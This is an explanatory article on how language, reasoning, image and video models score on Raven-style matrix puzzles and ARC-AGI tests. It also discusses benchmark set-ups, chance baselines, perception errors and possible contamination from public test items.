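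Similar accuracy doesn't show that a model solves the problems the way people do. Shah and colleagues recommend also comparing which problems models and people get wrong. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives an example from 2010, when researchers tested CogSketch, a program that compares drawings by matching their parts, on Raven's standard test. The four matrices it failed were among the six that people found hardest.

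### Longer rows and larger numbers

*I-RAVEN-X* makes digit matrices harder in several ways. Camposampiero and colleagues started from the Center configuration of Balanced-RAVEN, where each panel has one object with a type, a size and a colour. One row of an ordinary problem reads

(3, 5, 5), (6, 5, 5), (4, 5, 5)

The second row is (4, 3, 1), (3, 3, 1), (6, 3, 1). The first attribute is therefore a distribution of three values (3, 4 and 6), and the other two are constant within each row. The third row starts with (6, 1, 7), (4, 1, 7), so the missing panel is (3, 1, 7).

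The harder versions keep RAVEN's four rules but have ten panels per row and up to 1,000 values per attribute. They can also include irrelevant attributes or replace each value with a set of possible values and their probabilities.

| Version | How a row starts |
|---|---|
| 3 panels, 10 values | (3, 5, 5), (6, 5, 5), … |
| 10 panels, 100 values | (6, 16, 9), (7, 15, 9), … |
| 10 panels, 1,000 values | (917, 854, 889), (290, 853, 889), … |
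| The same with irrelevant attributes | (917, 854, 889, 837, 449, 40, …), … |
| The same with uncertain values | (916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53 or 918 with 0.26, …), … |

In the three versions with 1,000 values, the first attribute is a distribution of ten values, which reappear in a shifted order in the other rows. The second attribute falls by one from panel to panel, and the third is constant.

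The next table shows how many problems each model solved. GPT-4 and Llama-3 are ordinary language models. The others are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer.

| Model | 3 panels, 10 values | 10 panels, 100 values | 10 panels, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 21 prompts per problem | 93.2% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, 7 prompts | 74.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
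| Llama-3 70B, 21 prompts | 85.0% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3 70B, 7 prompts | 79.0% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, smaller version | 78.4% | 67.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-4 reached 93.2% when the researchers asked about each of the three attributes separately, seven times each, and took the majority answer. When they asked about the whole panel seven times, its accuracy on ordinary problems fell to 74.8%. The reasoning models received each problem once, but they generated between 4,500 and 19,500 tokens per problem on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4.

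### What the arithmetic scores measure

Camposampiero and colleagues found the clearest difference between ordinary and reasoning models on attributes that follow addition or subtraction. The ordinary models' average accuracy on these attributes fell from 59.3% on the easiest version to 4.4% on the one with 1,000 values. The reasoning models (o3-mini at high effort and the full R1) fell only from 80.5% to 63.0%.

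The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The reasoning models picked one of eight answer panels, and half the panels in a balanced answer set have the correct value for any given attribute, so guessing would score 50% on arithmetic. GPT-4 and Llama-3 scored close to zero, so they probably wrote out the missing values instead of picking a panel. If the reasoning models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the value, o3-mini's 60.1% means it worked out about 20% of the arithmetic attributes, and R1's 65.8% means about 32%. GPT-4 scored 8.4%, so the reasoning models were still better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published averages.

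GPT-4 did badly on arithmetic rules, which is not obvious from its overall scores. Type never follows an arithmetic rule, and size and colour each follow one in a quarter of the problems. A model that gets everything else right and guesses on arithmetic, with half its guesses correct, gets each of these two attributes right 7/8 of the time and solves (7/8)² = 77% of the problems. GPT-4's score on the version with 1,000 values was almost exactly that, at 76.6%.

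### Irrelevant attributes and uncertain values

The researchers tested o3-mini and R1 on the remaining difficulties, using rows of ten panels and 1,000 values.

| Added difficulty | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| 1 irrelevant attribute | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| 3 irrelevant attributes | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| 5 irrelevant attributes | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| 10 irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
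| Uncertain values, true value at least 70% likely | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Uncertain values, true value at least 51% likely | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| 10 irrelevant attributes and uncertain values (51%) | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Each difficulty alone lowered accuracy by at most 20 points, but combining them brought both models close to chance. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cannot follow several possible outcomes at once. However, the puzzles don't require this, because the true value is always more likely than all the alternatives combined. A solver can keep the most likely value in each place, ignore the rest and treat the problem as an ordinary one.

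The length of the problem is another possible cause, which the researchers also mention. An ordinary problem has 48 numbers. If the irrelevant attributes are also written as sets of values with probabilities, the hardest version has almost 2,900. The researchers capped the reasoning at 25,000 tokens and counted a missing answer as a vote for the first answer panel. o3-mini averaged about 18,500 tokens on the hardest version, so it may have reached the cap on some problems. The cap can't explain R1's result, because R1 averaged only about 7,100 tokens.

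All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are no guide to what later models can do.

### Pictures and strings of characters

Many newer models accept images, so researchers can test them on the pictures themselves. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) does this with ten models released in 2025. Its benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three psychological tests, including Raven's.

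The image version uses 20 problems from each of RAVEN's seven figure configurations, with the grid and the eight answer panels combined into a single picture. A custom program also generated 200 text problems, in which every panel is a string of characters. Each problem has one rule for the rows and one for the columns. In the row 4kp, 7mwqa, 2hfbxte, for example, each string is two characters longer than the last, and a column rule could require each string to start with a digit.

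The models answered the text problems twice, once by choosing from eight strings and once by writing their own. A program accepted any written string that satisfied the rules. The table shows image scores averaged over the seven configurations and the text scores from the paper's main text. A dash means no score is available.

| Solver | Images, eight choices | Text, eight choices | Text, free answer |
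|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | – | – |
| GLM 4.6V | 35.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | – | – |
| GLM 4.5V | 12.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0% | – | – |
| People | 84.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The human score for images comes from the students in the original RAVEN study, though Haznitrama and colleagues report it as 81.4%. The text scores come from nine people who answered 15 questions in each format. Their scores varied widely, so the averages are rough.

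Choosing from a list helped some models and not others. When they had to write their own answers, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.5 points lower and Grok 4 Fast 13.5 points lower, while GPT-5 scored 6.5 points higher. A list lets a solver eliminate wrong answers, but it can also mislead. Switching off step-by-step reasoning in four models significantly raised accuracy on the multiple-choice text problems. The researchers suspect that long reasoning had made the models more likely to choose misleading wrong answers. On images and free answers, the effects were mixed.

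The images come from the original RAVEN, which has flawed answer sets. The models received all eight answer panels in one picture, so they could have used the shortcut those flaws allow, but their low scores suggest that they mostly didn't.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

People found the pictures much easier than the strings, while the models tended to do better on the strings. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with images lies in the models, not in the task. But the string puzzles include rules about vowels and sorted letters that RAVEN lacks, so the comparison changes the rules as well as the format.

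The Center configuration allows a closer comparison, because the easiest version of I-RAVEN-X presents the same kind of problem in text form. The reasoning models o3-mini and R1 solved 78% to 93% of these text problems. The ten models in NeuroCognition are all newer, but they solved only 5% to 55% of the Center problems presented as images. NeuroCognition's scores are imprecise, with 20 images per configuration, but a gap this large across ten models is unlikely to be chance. Since the rules are the same, most of the errors on images probably came from misreading the pictures.

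TrackingAI, a website that gives matrix problems to language models, makes a similar comparison using the same questions in both formats. In June 2025, its IQ score for OpenAI's o3 was 133 with written descriptions of the puzzles and 86 with the pictures.

Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for errors in the models' written reasoning. Some were errors of perception, in which the models described features that were not in the picture. Others were failures to find the rule, such as when a model missed a simple local pattern and proposed an elaborate one like a "symmetry grid". A third kind occurred only with free answers, when a model's string fitted the counts it had worked out but not the actual rules. In one problem, the answer needed five lower-case vowels and four capital letters. GPT-5 inferred that it needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has only four lower-case vowels.

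Written reasoning is imperfect evidence for this purpose. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer, for example by justifying an answer it had already chosen. A model that describes a feature that isn't in the picture may have misread the picture, or it may have chosen an answer first and then written a description to match.

Hints about which patterns to look for had no significant effect on the ten models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' problem is abstract reasoning. On the images, though, a hint about rules would hardly help a model that had misread the shapes.

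### Drawing the missing panel

Video models generate a short clip from an image and a written instruction. Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, tested whether they can solve puzzles by drawing the solution. Six models each received 15 matrix problems with the last panel missing and made an eight-second video for every problem. The models had no answer panels to choose from, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

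People and GPT-4o independently compared the final frame with the correct solution and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.949 across all the puzzles in the study.

OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 73% of the matrix problems, Luma's Ray 2 solved none, and the six models averaged 42%. Sora 2 did well when the shape or the number of objects changed step by step, but often failed on rotations and on problems with several rules. Google's Veo 3.0 was good at sequences of colours and simple rotations.

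Sora 2's 73% is 11 correct answers out of 15, so its accuracy on a larger set could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 89%. The puzzles were also simpler than RAVEN's. In one type, a triangle turns into a square and then a circle. If every row repeats that sequence, a model could solve the problem by copying the panel above the gap.

The score is also based only on the final frame, so it doesn't show whether a model that failed misread the grid, chose the wrong rule or drew the right panel badly. Deng found clear patterns in the failures but had no systematic way to explain them.

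### Perfect scores on a public test

The newest results on matrix problems come from TrackingAI. Every week its founder, the journalist Maxim Lott, gives more than 30 models an online test from Mensa Norway, which has 35 matrix problems of increasing difficulty. Some models see the pictures, and others read descriptions of them.

By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered every question correctly in seven tests in a row, according to the Chinese news site 网易 (NetEase), in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026). Astra worked from the pictures. TrackingAI converts a perfect score to an IQ of 151, but the points above 145 are an extrapolation because Mensa Norway reports no higher scores for people.

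In early 2024, some models answered only six questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, answered 25 correctly in September of that year. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 GPT 5.4 Pro shared the highest score, 145, while working from the pictures. The best models had thus closed the large gap between text and image results seen on this test in mid-2025.

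Other kinds of image remain harder. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, was 64% in November 2026, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Models taking this test have to interpret the scientific evidence in an image as well as see it.

### Whether the models had seen the puzzles

Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online, so a model's training data may include its questions and discussions of the answers. Researchers call this contamination. The article about the perfect scores prints question 33, the hardest for the models, and gives its answer.

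Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline. In 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Contamination could explain the 20-point difference, but so could harder questions. In Lott's earlier results, o1 kept a clear lead over other models on his new questions, so its improvement can't have come only from memorized answers.

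The perfect scores of 2026 are similarly hard to interpret. The test was equally public for all the models, so contamination alone would not easily explain why only two solved question 33 and only five solved question 35. But the answers may have been in only some developers' training data, and stronger models may also have memorized more. Scores on new questions of the same difficulty would be better evidence.

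The test problems and answers for RAVEN and Balanced-RAVEN are also available online, so models may have memorized them. *I-RAVEN-X* reduces this risk by generating new problems. GPT-4 did much worse on the new problems, but they were also harder, so the drop could be due to either memorization of the public problems or the added difficulty. R1's accuracy rose slightly, from 80.6% on the public problems to 84.0% on the new ones with 100 values, which is some evidence that it did not rely on remembered answers.

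### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests also require finding an unfamiliar rule, but their organiser, ARC Prize, keeps some of the tasks unpublished to limit contamination. An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, without any answers to choose from. The tasks don't draw on a short list of rules as RAVEN's problems do.

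*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people without training. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, three companies had models above 93%. The table gives their scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

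| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 is less like a matrix problem, because it consists of small games without instructions, in which a model has to find out by trial and error what its actions do and what the goal is. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% comes from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

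A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups for the previous version of the model. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

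Astra recorded the objects in a game, their coordinates and the effects of its actions in a compact shorthand it had invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3". These notes resemble the digit matrices of 2023, except that Webb and colleagues had to supply the symbolic description of each puzzle themselves.

These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 would do far better on RAVEN's images than the models of 2025 did. Haznitrama and colleagues compared image scores on RAVEN with ARC-AGI-2 scores for six models and found a correlation of 0.87, but it falls to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six on both tests. ARC-AGI tasks are also stored as grids of numbers, so a model can solve them without interpreting a picture. Astra's perfect score on the Mensa pictures is more direct evidence that a model can now read and solve a matrix problem, though that test is public.
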